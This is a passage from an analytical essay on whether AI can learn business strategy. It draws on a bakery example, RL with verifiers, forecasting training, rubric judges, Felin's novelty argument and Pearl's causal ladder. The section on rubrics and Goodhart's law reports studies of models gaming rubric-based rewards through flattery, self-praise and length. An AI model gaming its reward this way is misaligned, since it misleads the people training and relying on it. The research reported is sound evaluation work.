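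4. It adjusts the model's parameters a little, so that the words of the passing solutions become more probable and the words of the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.
5. It moves on to another task, and repeats the process over many thousands of them.

This is a simplified version of a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Nobody has to tell the model which line of a program was wrong. Good habits appear more often in passing solutions than in failing ones, so over many tasks the adjustments favour them. But the model learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If all 16 solutions pass, or all 16 fail, every number in step 3 is zero and the task doesn't change the model.

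### The same loop on the bakery's decision

Now suppose the developer gives the model the bakery's accounts and asks for a plan for expanding into the neighbouring country. The model writes 16 plans as easily as it wrote 16 programs. One proposes small shops in railway stations, another proposes a franchise, and another advises against expanding. But the owners can carry out only one plan, so the other 15 never get a score and there is nothing to compare its result with.

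If the owners choose the station shops and the chain has earned €2 million abroad five years later, the developer still can't tell whether the reward should be high or low, because nobody can know what a franchise would have earned. If it would have earned €3 million, the station shops were a mistake. The developer will also have replaced the model several times during those five years.

The €2 million reflects not only the plan but also the manager whom the owners sent abroad, the rents she negotiated and hundreds of later decisions about menus and staff. Rewarding the plan in training would make every part of it more probable, including any bad advice that luck or a good manager had made up for. In coding, training on thousands of other tasks would correct this sort of error. But the bakery has only one neighbouring country to enter, and trying the other 15 plans in 15 other countries would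 make it hard to tell whether the plans or the countries caused the different results.

### Does AI need a verifier to improve?

AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from cases like these in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, and others are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make training easier: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as better or worse rather than just right or wrong.

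The bakery's plan has at most one of these properties, since profit would rank the plans if anyone knew the profit from each. In the other respects it resembles the diet. The owners disagree about what would count as success, checking a plan takes years, only one plan can be checked at a time, and the result depends heavily on luck.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. So even if AI were getting better at hard-to-verify work, few well-known tests would show it. Pretraining also gives models many abilities without scoring them on any particular task, and METR's rating of AI-designed tests apparently rose within a year even though no program could score them. Wei's law is probably true as a tendency, but it doesn't follow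 that AI makes no progress where checking is hard.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar ranking in 2025 while considering whether AI could automate AI safety research. The easiest work to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where a single measurement shows whether there was progress. Next is normal science, where researchers argue over what an experiment means but can run another. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people can do little except think and argue. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, because disagreements about it last so long.

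Carlsmith's ranking depends on how people can check work rather than on the thinking needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. By the same standard, strategic judgments fall at all three levels. The bakery chain can check its demand forecast against sales figures and test a lower price in a few shops. But to decide whether to remain a bakery or become a café chain that also bakes, its owners mostly have to think and argue. Governments choosing which industry to back, and research groups choosing a question for the next five years, are often in the same position.

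Carlsmith finds current models already decent at philosophy, and better than most bright undergraduates. He also points out that conceptual work might be easier to automate in one respect, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. He does not conclude that it will be the last kind of work AI automates. His assessment of current models is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, models can become useful at work that is almost impossible to verify.

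### How many outcomes it takes to recognise skill

The claim that real outcomes are too rare and noisy can be made exact. The number of outcomes needed to tell two strategists apart grows with

(noise / difference in quality)²

where noise is how much results vary through luck, and the difference in quality is the gap between the two strategists' average results. Doubling the noise means waiting for four times as many outcomes, and so does halving the gap.

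Suppose an impartial judge could mark each of a strategist's decisions right or wrong. The owners want to know whether she is right 60% of the time or only 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. They accept a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for a skilled strategist, and want an 80% chance of recognising skill if she has it. Those two error rates correspond to multipliers of 1.645 and 0.842 in the standard formula, so the number of independent decisions they need is

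n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153

At three big decisions a year, that would take 51 years. If the strategist were right 55% of the time, it would take about 617 decisions, or 206 years. Only a very large difference would show up within a normal career. If the strategist were right 75% of the time, about 23 decisions would be enough, which would take less than eight years.

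A developer could avoid the wait by pooling decisions from many companies, since 51 companies making three decisions each produce 153 in a year. But a recession or a rise in the price of flour would affect many of them at once, so their results wouldn't be independent. If the results of any two decisions had a correlation of just 0.1, the 153 decisions would provide about as much information as 9 independent ones, and adding more companies could never raise that above 10. Comparing companies that made different choices in the same year removes some of these shared effects, and covering many years and industries removes more.

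The calculation also assumes that people learn nothing from a decision except whether it was right. The bakery's owners might find out that customers loved the bread but the station rents were too high, which is far more useful than knowing only that they lost €300,000. People and models can both learn from such details. Training a model also doesn't require all 153 decisions to come from one strategist, because the model can learn from many strategists at once. The 51 years are a bigger problem for the strategist, who can learn directly only from her own career.

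### When experience teaches people well

Psychologists asked when people can learn from outcomes long before anyone tried to train language models on them. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. They argue that intuition is reliable only if cues a person could notice have a stable relationship to what happens next, which they call high validity, and the person has had long practice with quick and clear feedback.

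Nurses in one study could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They could learn the signs because the signs were real and they had seen many sick babies. Someone who picks individual shares has no such signs to learn, because the current price already reflects any public information that would predict the future price. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political events, like share prices, effectively unpredictable.

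High validity doesn't require certainty, however. Poker and warfare both count as high-validity in their scheme because good moves reliably improve the chance of winning, even though both involve rivals and a lot of luck. So rivals and uncertainty aren't enough to make strategy impossible to learn.

In *Strategic decisions: When can you trust your gut?*, McKinsey asked Klein and Kahneman whether market entry, mergers and research investments count as high-validity environments. Klein said that none of them really does, but that there is still enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence, because executives can miss whole aspects of a problem, such as a rival who is further ahead with the same product.

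Whether more feedback would help AI depends on which of Kahneman and Klein's conditions strategy fails to meet. If almost nothing the owners could know predicts which country would suit them, no amount of feedback will make anyone good at choosing one, and AI is at no special disadvantage. If reliable signs exist but the owners see too few cases to learn them, a model with more cases could still learn them.

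In the intermediate case, where the signs exist but are weak, simple formulas have often beaten people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than professionals in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. The formulas were often wrong too, but they picked up weak signs and applied them the same way every time, while a person may judge the same case differently on different days. Noisy outcomes can therefore favour machines. But Kahneman and Klein also say a good formula requires a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the result, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A loan company has all of these, whereas the bakery has hardly any similar cases and no guarantee that its market will stay the same.

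#### Feedback that misleads

Even plentiful feedback can teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the situation in which someone learns with the situation in which they use what they learned. The two match in a "kind" environment, apart from random error, but differ systematically in a "wicked" one. The paper's best example is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before diagnosing them and was always right, because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

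Business has several of the wicked features that Hogarth and colleagues describe. Failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so the survivors make success look more likely than it is. Journalists study successful companies to explain their success, without checking whether failed companies did the same things. Managers who have a bad result with a new process tend not to try it again, so they never find out whether the first attempt was just unlucky.

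A language model trained on many business books and case studies will learn from the same skewed sample. Hogarth and colleagues note that a larger sample may not help when the mismatch is systematic. The shortage of good feedback is therefore more serious than a shortage of cases. Even a hundred thousand market entries would still come from companies that chose to enter, usually because they expected to do well. The developer would also need some idea of what happened to comparable companies that did not enter, or what would have happened if they had.

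### Can strategy be made verifiable?

Felipe Csaszar accepts that strategy is hard to verify, but in his essay in *Can AI Do Strategy?* he argues that AI can do strategy if researchers build the measurements that would let it learn. He calls this "building the gradient", after the direction in which a training program moves a model's parameters to improve its score.

Csaszar proposes three kinds of measurement. Performance benchmarks would test how well a system predicts results it hasn't seen, such as how a company's share price reacts to a strategic announcement or how well a product launch goes. In comparative evaluations, experts would rate AI plans against human ones for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Capability assessments would test qualities that matter in a chief executive, including attitude to risk and the ability to reason about causes and what would have happened otherwise.

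Share prices, expert ratings and capability assessments are all available much sooner than five years of profit, but none of them measures whether a strategy worked. A share price reacts within hours, but it reflects what investors expect, and they can be wrong. Expert ratings show which plans impress experts. A capability assessment is only useful if high scorers go on to make better decisions, and checking that requires the slow outcomes the assessment was meant to replace. Researchers could still use a modest number of real outcomes to find out which quick measurements predict them, then train on those measurements. This would need far fewer real outcomes than training on the outcomes directly.

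Csaszar also thinks that computing power can make up for weak judgment. Chess programs evaluate positions roughly but search enormous numbers of moves, and he expects AI to search millions of combinations of business models and markets in a similar way. The analogy is partly right. Suppose a system scores 1,000 plans, its errors are random, and both the errors and the plans' true quality follow bell curves with the same spread. The top-scoring plan will appear to be about 4.6 standard deviations better than average. About half of that will be error, but the plan will still be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, ahead of almost 99% of the others. A poor evaluator can therefore find good plans if its errors are random. Chess programs have the further advantage that they can correct a bad evaluation by looking ahead, because the rules determine exactly where each move leads.

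#### Training on forecasts

Forecasting is the area where developers have made the most progress in training models on real outcomes. They collect questions about events, give the model only information from before each event, and ask for a probability. The reward is usually based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

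Training on forecasts avoids the worst problem with the bakery's plans. A forecast doesn't usually affect the event, so one result can score all 16 of a model's attempts at a question, and the attempts can be compared again. Using past events also removes the wait, because the results are already known. Even with live questions, a developer can store the predictions and assign the rewards once the results are known. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does this, and reports that three open models improved over time as their predictions came true or failed.

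The results show that models can learn from noisy, one-off events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Its best system, which combined seven trained models, reached a Brier score of 0.190 and beat much larger models. In a simulation, it made a $52 profit from bets at market prices, a return of 10%. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of a model with 32 billion parameters by 27% and halved the gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often events occurred. The improved model did better than one from the same family seven times its size, including on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

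Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web and read pages before answering, using more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. A difference that small could easily be luck, but matching a large commercial model so cheaply is still impressive. *AlphaBet* (2026) comes closer to strategy by training a model to revise its forecasts as news arrives. Most earlier work trained models on separate forecasts, each made at a single date.

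*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough can drift towards predictions near 0% or 100%, which probably means their predictions no longer reflect the evidence properly.

The more important limitation is that forecasting is only part of making a strategic choice. A model might estimate a 60% chance that station shops would make money, but if the owners choose a franchise instead, nobody learns whether the shops would have. The developer can train on companies that did open station shops, but this raises Hogarth's problem, since those companies had reasons to think the shops would work. This training also can't reward a model for thinking of an option that wasn't on the list. The simulated bets come closest to a strategic decision because they commit money against other people's judgment, but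 someone had already narrowed the choice to which side to bet on. There is good evidence that training on slow, noisy outcomes can improve the forecasting part of strategy, but none of these experiments tested whether the trained models also made better strategic decisions.

#### Training in simulators

With a simulator, the training program could run each of the bakery's 16 plans through five simulated years a thousand times, with different luck each time, and have an average score for each plan within minutes. A similar method has helped people. Hogarth and colleagues found that people who repeatedly experienced the results of a random process gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

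Those experiments worked because the researchers knew the true probabilities. To simulate the neighbouring country, a developer would have to know how customers there would respond to the bread and what local rivals would do, which is what the owners are trying to find out. If the simulator doesn't allow for a rival copying the station shops, training will favour plans that are easy to copy. Building many simulators with different assumptions would help, because the model would have to find plans that work in most of them, but it still couldn't prepare for a response that none of them included.

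#### Rubrics and Goodhart's law

Developers can also have another AI model mark the plans against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. If the judge gives criterion k a mark s of 1 when a plan meets it and 0 when it doesn't, and w is the weight of the criterion, the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose a rubric for the bakery gives 3 points for considering how rivals will respond, 2 for estimating costs and 1 for including a way to withdraw. A plan that covers rivals and withdrawal but not costs gets 4/6, or about 0.67. Scoring takes seconds, works for any number of plans and doesn't require a real outcome.

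The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, a plan can meet the criterion on rivals with a confident but completely wrong paragraph about them. Searching 1,000 plans was safe because the judge's errors were random, but during training they no longer are. If the judge overrates a certain style, training will keep moving the model towards it.

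*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this with two judges. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family mark the same answers. If the training judge's marks keep rising well above the stronger judge's, the model is learning to get high marks from the training judge rather than to answer better. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so the comparison can show that a score is inflated but not what the true score should be.

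Such inflation does happen. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that score better through flattery, self-praise and length, which are harder to catch than a program that cheats on a test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training judges with a panel of three leading models and found that stronger training judges greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the rubric left out important faults, training raised the score but made the answers worse overall. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges comparing the answers without it preferred the original model.

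This is a particular problem for strategy because the important considerations differ from one decision to the next, and when a plan fails, the cause is often something nobody listed. Economist Tom Cunningham expects documents of all kinds to come with checklists that AI models have verified, and *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) gives an example with four items: accurate facts, consistent logic, a novel central idea and readable prose. A plan for the bakery could pass all four and still lose the owners' money. Checks like these would help reject careless plans but would be much less useful for identifying the best of the careful ones.

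#### Transfer from fields that are easy to check

Developers may not have to score models on strategy if training in other fields makes the models better at it. A model that has practised maths and coding might learn to question its assumptions, compare alternatives and notice when a plan contradicts itself, and might do the same when it looks at a bakery's accounts. Companies make a similar assumption when they hire an engineer as chief executive.

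There is little evidence on transfer. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained improved on Metaculus questions as well as on questions constructed for the experiment, so its gains weren't limited to one set of questions, but both sets test forecasting. In the rubric experiments, training sometimes raised scores without improving the overall quality of even the same kind of answer. None of these 2025 and 2026 results shows whether training on code, forecasts or rubrics improves strategic choices, as judged by what happened afterwards.

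Carlsmith suggests that when people can't judge an output well, they can judge the process that produced it, especially how the system behaves where they can check its work. An owner who can't evaluate a five-year plan might reasonably trust a system that had done well on many decisions with known results. Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard at training AI on tasks that are hard to evaluate, because so much valuable work, including business strategy, is of that kind. If he is right, feedback will become less scarce, though companies still won't be able to observe how the franchise would have done under a plan its owners never tried.

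### A shortage of scores or a difference in kind?

Scarce and slow feedback is a good reason to expect strategy to be automated later than coding. Real outcomes are much scarcer in strategy, and every substitute so far either covers only part of the decision or can be gamed. But this is no reason to think AI would still do worse at strategy if it had equal feedback.

Supporters of the difficulty view could reply that the shortage of feedback is inherent to strategy. The bakery's owners can never see both what happens if they enter the neighbouring country and what happens if they stay at home. This is true, and it means strategy can never be as easy to verify as sudoku. But medicine has the same limit, since no patient can both take a drug and go without it. Trials such as MASAI get round this by comparing very many similar patients, so the obstacle for strategy is again a lack of similar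 cases.

Scarce feedback also affects people, in some ways more than it affects AI. The bakery's strategist will make perhaps a hundred big decisions, get muddled results from most of them, and retire before anyone can tell whether she did better than chance. If outcomes were the only way to learn strategy, she should be bad at it too. Anyone who uses this argument against AI has to explain why people do better with the same poor feedback. People may need fewer examples, just as a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of each. They may also be able to work out what a new course of action would do without having seen anything like it, an ability Felin thinks AI lacks.

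## The argument from novelty and causal reasoning

Teppo Felin's case against AI strategists doesn't depend on a shortage of feedback, so it fits the difficulty view better. He thinks a language model has no means of reasoning beyond what people have already written, and that more records of past market entries would only teach it more about the past. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, contrasted prediction from data with the way people build theories about causes. Felin restated the argument more strongly in 2026, in his own essay in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, and it has four steps:

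1. A language model learns statistical patterns from text that people wrote before its training ended.
2. Everything it produces restates or recombines those patterns.
3. Strategy requires new causal theories about futures that the old text doesn't describe.
4. So a language model cannot do strategy.

Almost everyone accepts that models learn from old text, but people disagree about whether this limits them to restating and recombining it, and about whether human strategists do anything else.

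Felin and Holweg describe a language model as "translation generalized", a machine for restating something in different words. They also compare models with children. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in its first five years, while the models of early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 350,000 times as much. Yet children produce sentences unlike any they have heard, which Felin and Holweg attribute to children forming theories that go beyond the data. Children also see, touch and try things, but the comparison is still good evidence that people need less text than models do. It is weaker evidence that models can't go beyond their data.

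In a footnote, Felin and Holweg allow that future AI systems might replicate the human reasoning they describe. In a later essay, Felin makes the stronger claim that AI is backward-looking "by construction", which would also apply to future systems that learn in the same way.

### Galileo and the model of 1633

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, and asked whether Galileo is right that the Earth goes round the sun. Books by Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of their followers would far outnumber those by Copernicus and his few supporters, and the old astronomy predicted the planets' movements remarkably well. So the model would say Galileo was deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular and wrong. In their view, a model's answers depend only on how often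 claims appear in its training text, and they are right only when true claims happen to be more common.

The thought experiment is about judging a theory rather than inventing one. Copernicus had published in 1543 and Galileo's defence of the theory came out in 1632, so the theory was already in the text. Most scholars of 1633 had read the same books and would have given the same answer as the imagined model. If that answer shows that the model can't do science, it also shows that most of those scholars couldn't. Galileo's advantage over them was partly his telescope, through which he had seen that Jupiter had moons and that Venus went through phases like our moon's.

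Flight is a longer example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that human flight would take another one to ten million years. Anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have given up. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry" and argue that new knowledge depends on it. The Wrights' theory divided flight into problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to work out which experiments to run.

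Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the stubborn belief turned out to be right. Many such beliefs are wrong. Galileo, for example, wrongly insisted that the tides proved the Earth's motion. Defying the evidence is useful only if someone can test the belief afterwards. The Wrights' theory mattered, but they also had an excellent way to test it, because they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of some 200 small wings in it.

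### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers in Zurich have built something close to the model of 1633. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents language models as a way of giving the past a voice. According to a summary on daily.dev, the project's Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. An ordinary model prompted to write as if it were 1913 still has later knowledge in its parameters, but these models were never trained on text from after their cutoffs. The project aims to help historians study how people wrote and thought at the time, without hindsight.

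Felin says such a model can't reason about new problems or the future, because it reproduces the dominant beliefs of its time. He reports no experiment that shows this. A failure wouldn't prove much either, because it could be due to the model's small size. Its 80 billion training tokens are about 1/160 of what the models of early 2024 were trained on.

A success would be more informative. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Around the same time, the astronomer Percival Lowell told the public that intelligent beings had dug canals on Mars. A researcher could give the 1913 model the evidence for many minority views of the time and check whether it rates the ones that turned out to be right higher than the experts of 1913 did. To test invention, the researcher could remove Wegener's work from the training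 text, supply the fossil and coastline evidence he started from, and see if the model suggests that continents move. For either test, the researcher would need to check carefully that the training text contained no later editions or misdated books.

### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes causal reasoning as a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *Seeing doing and imagining*, Kinni recommends that managers use the ladder to judge how well their companies analyse decisions.

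Suppose 20 of the bakery chain's 60 shops are in railway stations and 40 are on residential streets. A station shop takes €3,000 a day and a street shop takes €1,500, and staying open late adds €100 a day to either. The chain keeps 16 of the station shops open late but only 8 of the street shops.

The late shops then average €2,600 a day and the others about €1,667. This €933 difference is an association. It helps predict a shop's sales from its opening hours, but a manager who extended those hours would gain less than €933, because the late shops are mostly at busy sites.

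The effect of an intervention is what happens when the owners set the hours themselves. With z for the type of site, the calculation is

E[sales | do(late)] = Σ E[sales | late, z] × P(z)

where "do" marks a deliberate action and the sum covers both types of site. It gives 20/60 × €3,100 + 40/60 × €1,600 = €2,100 for opening every shop late, against €2,000 for closing them all early. The true effect is €100.

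A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a shop stayed open late last year and lost money. Nobody can rerun the year to see whether the shop would have made a profit by closing at six, so the owners need to explain why that particular shop lost money.

Neither people nor AI can work out the effect of an intervention from associations alone. The formula gives the right answer only to someone who knows that the site affects both the hours and the sales. The owners learned this from running shops, and a model can learn it from text about shops. A model can learn more than associations from text because people also write about experiments and their results. An AI system that controlled the opening hours could also run a trial.

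However, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman reports in her essay in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that models are better at recognising that one event often follows another than at applying a causal principle in a new setting. She adds that the reasoning they write out is fragile. The studies she cites for these claims are from 2023 to 2025, so they may understate what current models can do.

### Four levels of strategic reasoning

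Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger adapt Pearl's ladder to strategy in their introduction to *Can AI Do Strategy?* and add a fourth level. Their third level differs slightly from Pearl's counterfactuals because it covers actions the firm hasn't tried yet as well as pasts that didn't happen.

| Level of the causal ladder | General question | The bakery's version | What could supply an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
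| 1. Prediction | What will happen if X continues? | How much will the sixty shops sell next year if sales keep growing? | Past sales |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do X? | How much would late opening or a lower price add to sales? | A trial, or a careful comparison of similar shops |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did Y instead? | How would station shops do in the neighbouring country, where the chain has never traded? | Other firms' experience, if it is similar enough |
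| 4. Building a new model | What model would make Z possible? | What kind of business could sell fresh bread in villages too small for a shop? | Very little until someone tries it |

Their example of the third level is Apple, which had done well by designing its own phone chips and reasoned that the same would work for laptops. Their example of the fourth is Sam Walton's design of Walmart. They consider AI particularly powerful at prediction, but think that framing problems and composing the theories that solve them "remains a distinctly human activity".

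They offer little direct evidence for that last judgment, and they take the opposite possibility seriously. Speech recognition improved when developers let programs learn from data instead of building in linguists' theories. Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech laboratory, joked that performance went up every time he fired a linguist. An AI system might likewise choose good strategies by prediction and search, without reasoning about causes as people do. The introduction leaves open whether this will happen.

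The line between extrapolating and building a new model is also blurred. Discount shops existed before Walmart, so one could describe Walton's idea as an extension of theirs, and people may be inclined to call an idea a new model only after it has succeeded. The bakery's decision about the neighbouring country belongs mostly at the third level, so an AI system that could never build a new model might still be able to make it.

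### Why breakthroughs might be out of reach

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, explains how training on text might produce the limit Felin describes. Common patterns appear far more often than rare ones in the training text, so a model learns them sooner and gives them more weight. When the model writes, it usually assigns most of the probability to a few possible next words, and a sampling rule then chooses among the likeliest. Top-p sampling, for example, might keep only the likeliest words whose combined probability reaches 90%. Because each stage favours the familiar, McBride concludes that models are superb at expressing what people have typically said about a subject, but filter out the unusual formulations from which breakthroughs often come.

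McBride therefore ranks strategic tasks by difficulty, placing summaries, document templates and standard frameworks at the easy end and breakthroughs beyond the reach of current models. McBride also says that nobody knows how far models can extrapolate from their training text, and that "mean" is a loose metaphor.

This reasoning is weak because a sentence can be absent from all the training text and still be very likely in its context. If a model uses familiar steps to multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the right answer is new, but it is also the most likely text to follow the written working. The recommendation "Close the shops and sell from the kitchen" consists of common words, and it might be a likely conclusion after three pages on high rents and idle ovens.

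Reinforcement learning can also make an answer likely, however rare it was in the training text. Felin and Holweg cite research in which models got rapidly worse when trained on their own output, but a verifier prevents much of that by removing bad output before training. Hullman points out that developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from what it learned in pretraining, because moving it too far makes it less stable. She also lists four studies in which models' ideas for innovations were less novel than people's. These findings are consistent with a pull towards the familiar, but McBride's conclusion about breakthroughs depends on there being a limit that models can't overcome.

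### Investors who adopted data tools

Some of the best evidence for Felin's side comes from venture capital, where investors back many young companies in the hope that a few will succeed hugely. Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied venture capital firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools to screen start-ups. These firms got better at picking companies that survived and raised more money, but only among businesses similar to earlier ones. They became less likely to back companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

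Bonelli measured similarity by comparing each start-up's business description with those of earlier start-ups in the same industry. Investors who adopt data tools may already differ from those who don't, so he looked for an outside event that pushed some investors to adopt the tools. HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* explains that he used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made software and web companies cheaper to start. Investors in those industries had more companies to screen and so more reason to automate. This makes it plausible that the tools caused the change, although cheaper computing could also have changed which companies were worth backing.

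These tools looked for patterns in the records of past start-ups. Bonelli's paper dates from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so it offers little evidence about language models. The result may also depend on what a tool is built to predict. A company with a 60% chance of doubling an investment returns 1.2 times the money on average, while one with a 3% chance of multiplying it by 100 returns 3 times. A tool that ranks companies by their chance of success will wrongly choose the first. Felin could reasonably reply that the records hold too few huge successes for any program to estimate the 3%, but human investors have seen even fewer.

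Data tools can also widen an investor's search. ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data Driven Venture Capitalists* describes a study that counts an investor as data-driven from the year it hires its first data scientist or similar employee. After adopting data tools, investors backed more companies outside the traditional centres of venture capital. Those companies were more likely than the ones in the centres to go public or reach a value of a billion dollars. So the same kind of tool can lead investors to back familiar types of business in new places.

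Felin also cites a 2025 study by Gius in which disagreement among the judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success. He takes this to mean that AI, which learns what is true of large populations, will miss the unusual cases that matter in strategy. But disagreement among judges is easy to measure, and a program can use it to predict success like any other variable.

### True and false analogies

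People often approach an unfamiliar decision by comparing it with a familiar one. In *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam tested how well people and language models matched several earlier cases to several new problems. The models found almost all the valid analogies but often accepted false ones, while people rarely used false analogies but often overlooked valid ones.

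In statistical terms, the models had high recall and the people had high precision. If ten earlier expansions by other retailers look relevant to the bakery but only four are, a manager who remembers just one of the four has 100% precision and 25% recall. A model that accepts nine of the ten, including all four, has 44% precision and 100% recall.

False analogies can be expensive, so a company that acted on every analogy the model accepted could do worse than one that relied on the manager's memory. But the difference may come from how readily each accepts a match rather than how well each can tell good matches from bad. A lower standard produces more true analogies and more false ones. Asking people and models to rank the cases, then comparing their top choices, would show whether the models are worse at telling good matches from bad or just less strict.

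### Firms whose AI stops exploring

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm leaves its strategy to AI. Each firm's AI has a catalogue of possibly trillions of business models, including new combinations of known parts. The AI predicts the results of each, chooses one and learns from what happens, but it never sees how the others would have done.

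The paper proves that the market ends up close to a "self-confirming equilibrium", in which each firm's strategy is the best one according to its predictions, and its predictions about the strategy it actually uses are almost perfect. A better strategy can stay untried in the catalogue because the system started with a low estimate of it and never gets a result that would correct that estimate.

Suppose station shops return a known 10% a year, and the bakery's system assigns cafés a 20% chance of returning 14% and an 80% chance of returning 4%, for an average of 6%. Trying cafés for a year would then lose the chain 4 percentage points on average. If they did well, the chain would gain 4 points in each later year, but the 20% chance of that makes the expected gain only 0.8 points a year. Over four years, the trial is expected to lose 4 points and win back 2.4, so the system stays with station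 shops and the chain never finds out whether cafés would have returned 14%.

Neshenko and Ryall assume that human managers can restart exploration by adding a business model that wasn't in the catalogue. They attribute this ability to a human capacity to be aware of one's own unawareness. Managers whose firms are doing well have little incentive to use it, and Neshenko and Ryall acknowledge that firms run entirely by people can get stuck in the same way. Their result is a good reason to worry about any strategist, human or AI, who learns only from options already chosen, but it can't show that people are better at escaping.

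### Recombining what is already known

Csaszar, also in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, replies to Felin that people too learn only from past experience, and that AI doesn't have to think like people to do well, just as aeroplanes don't have to flap their wings. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most innovation and strategy recombine existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of other people's research and failures.

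Felin answers that recombination alone explains very little, because nearly all combinations are useless. If the bakery's business involves ten choices with six options each, it has more than 60 million possible versions. He thinks people use a causal theory to decide which ones deserve attention. An owner who believes customers care about warm bread and not about the shop can ignore almost all of them. On Felin's account, a language model has information only about which elements have gone together before.

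This is a good description of how a capable strategist works, but a model can also propose a theory first and then search within it. Csaszar suggests systems in which one AI agent drafts a plan, another criticises it, and others simulate rivals and customers. The criticisms and simulations would guide the large-scale search he hopes for. But a business still can't quickly check which combinations are promising, the way a computer can check a mathematical proof.

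### Open problems in mathematics

A machine that only restated what it had read could not prove a new theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function cannot be zero. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects.

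OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so they are weak evidence for now. The results with Lean proofs are stronger evidence, because checking them doesn't depend on OpenAI's judgment or on how convincing the argument sounds. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement expresses the intended problem and that nobody had solved it before. Even a few results that pass these checks would refute the claim that models can only restate existing knowledge.

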